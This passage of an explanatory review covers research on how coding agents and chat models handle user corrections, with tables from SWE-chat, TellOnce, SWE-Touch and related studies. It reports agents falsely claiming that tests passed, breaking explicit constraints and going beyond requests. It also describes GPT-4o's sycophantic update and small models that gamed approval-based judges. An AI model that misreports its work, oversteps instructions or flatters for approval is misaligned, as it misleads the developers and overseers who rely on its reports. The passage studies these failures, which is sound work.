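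The 46% includes changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", so it is not an error rate. A language model judged most sessions to be largely successful. A different language model labelled the pushback, and in a sample of 100 it agreed with people about whether a prompt was pushback only 79% of the time. If all of its mistakes were false alarms, the true rate would be about 25%. If they were all missed pushback, it would be about 67%.

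Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by user behavior into three main types and an "other" category. *Expert nitpickers* keep the same goal and make precise corrections to how the agent pursues it. *Vague requesters* describe what they want broadly and leave the decisions to the agent. *Mind changers* alter the goal during the session. Expert nitpickers were the most common type, even in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the code. Mind changers accounted for only 5% of those sessions and 8% of the other sessions. A coding agent that gets a correction should therefore usually assume that the goal is the same and the method was wrong.

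Users often interrupted just as the agent finished a plan and was about to carry it out. That step made up 0.1% of the agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. A plan lets people object before any code changes, much as Koenemann and Belkin's editable list let searchers remove a word before it took effect.

Detailed direction also seems to help more than a brief steer. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI research agent design tests that were meant to be hard for other AI systems, so lower scores were better. On one test, a strong outside model scored 83 out of 100 when a person had given the agent a one-sentence aim, and 66 when the person had written a detailed specification. The detailed specification also came with a selection of source material, so the added detail may not explain the whole difference.

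The developers in *SWE-chat* are not typical users. They chose to install a logging tool from the company Entire.io, and they worked on public projects. About 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own code. If a developer gave up on the agent's work entirely, the tool didn't publish the session, so the worst failures may be missing.

### What the complaints are about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what had gone wrong. They combined 5,785 sessions from an earlier version of *SWE-chat* with 14,789 from another logging tool, and used a language model to find episodes where a developer's pushback revealed a breakdown. After a second check had removed almost half of the candidates, 16,118 remained. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine. An episode could belong to more than one category:

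| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% | Expanded a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Built infinite scrolling when asked for pagination |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Claimed that tests had succeeded when they hadn't |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Broke a feature that had worked before |
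| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | Blamed the cache for errors in particular files |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | Took a question as permission to change code |
| Ran a faulty command | 3% | Used the wrong file path |

The second row shows a problem familiar from retrieval. In 44% of those episodes, the request left an important gap and the agent filled it with a plausible guess. In the first row, by contrast, the researchers attributed about three-quarters of the broken-constraint episodes to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. In those cases the developer had expressed their intent well enough, and better inference from corrections would not have helped.

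Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of these breakdowns per user message fell. The share involving broken constraints or false reports grew, while the share involving faulty code shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more readily than respect for a developer's instructions, which is harder to measure.

In nine out of ten episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. But just 9% of episodes had a resolution recorded in the log, and in 91% of those the developer had to push back explicitly before the agent fixed the problem. Agents corrected themselves in 3%.

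These shares describe only complaints, but developers can also reject an agent's work silently by deleting the code, fixing it by hand or closing the window. Tang and colleagues note that this hides some problems more than others, because a broken instruction tends to provoke a reply, while a small bug is easy to fix without one. If developers complained about 80% of broken constraints but only 40% of faulty code, the two problems would be almost equally common, at a ratio of 48 to 45, even though the table shows broken constraints as more than twice as common.

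Users probably often correct agents silently. In *SWE-chat*, users deleted about 30% of agent-written code before committing their work. An agent could learn from these deletions by comparing its output with the committed version, although it would have to infer the reasons for them.

### Making a correction last

People reasonably expect an agent to remember a correction. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested whether remembering is enough. They collected 142 cases in which one developer had corrected a coding agent over about two months, and turned some of them into 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to check, such as cleaning up temporary files. The task descriptions didn't mention the preferences. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help, all of it based on the remaining cases:

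| What the agent received | Preferences it met |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on whether it followed them | 70.1% |

Agents broke almost half of the applicable preferences even when they were given every rule. Giving them only the relevant rules didn't help, so the length of the list was not the main problem. Sometimes an agent repeated a rule in its plan and then didn't follow it, which is also the most common failure in Tang and colleagues' table.

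Zhou and colleagues built their system, TellOnce, around this finding. When a user gives feedback, it works in several steps:

1. A language model decides whether the message contains a lasting requirement. "Looks good" does not, and neither does an instruction for the current task only.
2. It works out where the requirement applies, with any conditions and exceptions, and compares it with existing rules. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, the rule stays inactive.
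3. It writes a check for the rule if it can. Simple requirements get a program, and others get a question for a language model to judge. TellOnce tests each check on invented examples before using it.
4. In later tasks, it gives the agent the relevant rules, runs the checks, and can block an action or send the work back for revision. The user's current instructions take precedence over old rules.

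Because of the second step, "keep the old name" in the example of the renamed function would stay inactive until its scope became clear.

The researchers then tested the whole system with simulated users, who corrected the agents during a learning phase and stayed silent afterwards. On ClawArena, a set of tasks for AI agents, this is the share of rounds in which the agent broke at least one preference:

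| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between tasks | 99.8% | 100% | 98.8% |
| PGMem, the best rival system | 73.6% | 81.5% | 88.1% |
| All of TellOnce's rules, as text only | 54.6% | 58.7% | 86.3% |
| Full TellOnce | 34.7% | 39.2% | 68.8% |

Well-written rules helped the two GPT models more than the checks did, while Haiku gained little from the rules and more from having its work checked. On travel-planning tasks, the full system reduced violations to 13–15% with all three models. Task scores hardly changed in either test.

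This is good evidence that storing a correction and obeying it are separate problems. It is weaker evidence about how much real users would benefit, because all 29 preferences came from one person and the simulated users had fixed preferences for the system to discover. TellOnce also used extra computation for its checks, and the other systems didn't get an equal amount.

### Training a model on users' replies

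TellOnce leaves the model itself unchanged. A developer could instead train the model on corrections, so that it gives a better first answer next time. Liu and colleagues tried this with 20,000 conversations at a time in which users had complained. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the answers that had drawn complaints, either from the original prompt alone or with the complaint as a guide. The researchers then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the rewritten answers. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations:

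| | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Answers rewritten from the prompt alone | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions that people wrote for testing, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. Using the complaint helped on MT-Bench and hurt on WildBench. With LMSYS conversations, it helped one model on MT-Bench, made no difference to the other, and hurt both on WildBench.

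One explanation the researchers give is that WildBench requests are already specific. If someone asks for a chart and then complains that the axis has no label, the rewritten chart has a label they didn't originally ask for. Training on many such pairs teaches a model to add things people didn't ask for, which helps when requests are vague but does harm when they are complete. A separate scoring model's judgements are consistent with this. On LMSYS, it preferred the complaint-based answer 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% when it was given the original request alone.

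Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting the answer. Their method uses the fact that a model can often see what was wrong once it has read the user's reply. Suppose someone asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO, the model answers with a full sentence, and the person complains. The system gives the same model the original question again, this time with the complaint attached, and calculates how likely each word of the old answer would now be. (Strictly, it works with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.) The training signal for word $y_i$ is

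$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the word, $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's reply and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that word. If the complaint lowers a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If the reply doesn't affect a word, the signal is zero. An unrelated reply, such as a new question about arithmetic, therefore changes almost nothing, and the system doesn't need a separate step to decide which messages are feedback.

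Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. The largest, Qwen3-8B, improved slightly on all five tests. Its score for following precise instructions, for example, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Training on a random sample of conversations produced smaller gains, and Qwen3-8B's score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. These results look better than those of Liu and colleagues, but the models and tests were different, so the method may not be the reason.

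The method can also adapt to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

Training makes the scope of a correction harder to control, because changing a shared model affects all its users, including those who would have preferred the original reply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as the central problem and points out that a single reply may call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for any lasting change. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish an honest user from one who is steering the model towards unsafe behaviour, so the people on LMSYS who praised harmful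 answers would also be training it.

### When the user's correction is wrong

Coactive learning assumes that a user's edit usually improves the system's output. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an edit doesn't. The paper's analysis of the *SWE-chat* data found that users had changed the code themselves in 59% of sessions, so agents often work on files that the user is also editing.

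The SWE-Touch test gives an agent a bug to fix. When the agent reaches the relevant code, a simulated user makes a small, plausible edit that conflicts with the fix and sends a message about it. This can happen up to three times. The researchers checked that the edit didn't fix the bug and that a known correct fix would fail if the edit stayed.

Across nine models and 200 tasks, the edits lowered the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Models that did about equally well alone could differ considerably once a user interfered. The interruption itself did little harm, since small edits in the right direction left the average unchanged in the seven models that Tan and colleagues tested this way.

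In 63% of the cases where a user's wrong edit turned a success into a failure, the agent had left the user's conflicting code in place. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17% of its failures, but in 38% it replaced the code with something else that was wrong. Of the four models tested with and without a message about the edit, three did slightly worse when the user mentioned it.

An agent may have good reason to keep a user's edit, because in real work the user may know something that the bug report leaves out. SWE-Touch uses tests to determine who is right, but in practice an agent would often do best to point out the conflict and ask. The experiment does show that an agent shouldn't assume a user's edit is correct, because the user may be clear about the goal but wrong about the code.

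### Optimising for approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

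The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the button-based reward contributed.

A small difference in approval can be enough to make training favor a flattering answer over an honest one. Suppose the main reward gives the honest answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.75, while 70% of ratings for the honest answer and 90% for the flattering one are positive. If training uses a weighted average of the two signals, the flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than 20% of the weight.

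OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new model in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged.

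Approval can mislead a system even without flattery. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied very small language models that worked during a simulated day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In one set of experiments, the model shopped online for simulated customers. When the judge knew the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

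Kongsilp then used a judge that could see only the customer's request and reaction. In one case, a customer wanted loafers and the model bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt the top score. After one night, three of the five models trained this way had almost completely stopped buying things. Each had learned from between one and three such failures.

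An improved judge first checked whether the user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 16%. Four of five models then stayed close to the best possible score for two weeks but later declined because clear verdicts were scarce. The fifth collapsed after a single misread reaction. These models were tiny and learned heavily from their own recent work, so larger ones may be less fragile.

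Reading customers' reactions correctly didn't help the judge when the customers didn't know the outcome. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database, so they couldn't tell whether the model had really changed their booking. Of the attempts the judge accepted, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked the model.

Users of coding agents can be in the same position. If an agent reports that all the tests pass and the user replies "great", the user may be approving the report without having seen the tests. False reports appear in 23% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, counting only those that developers noticed. A system that learned from thanks would reward the false reports that nobody caught, so it should check the outcome before counting thanks as evidence of good work.
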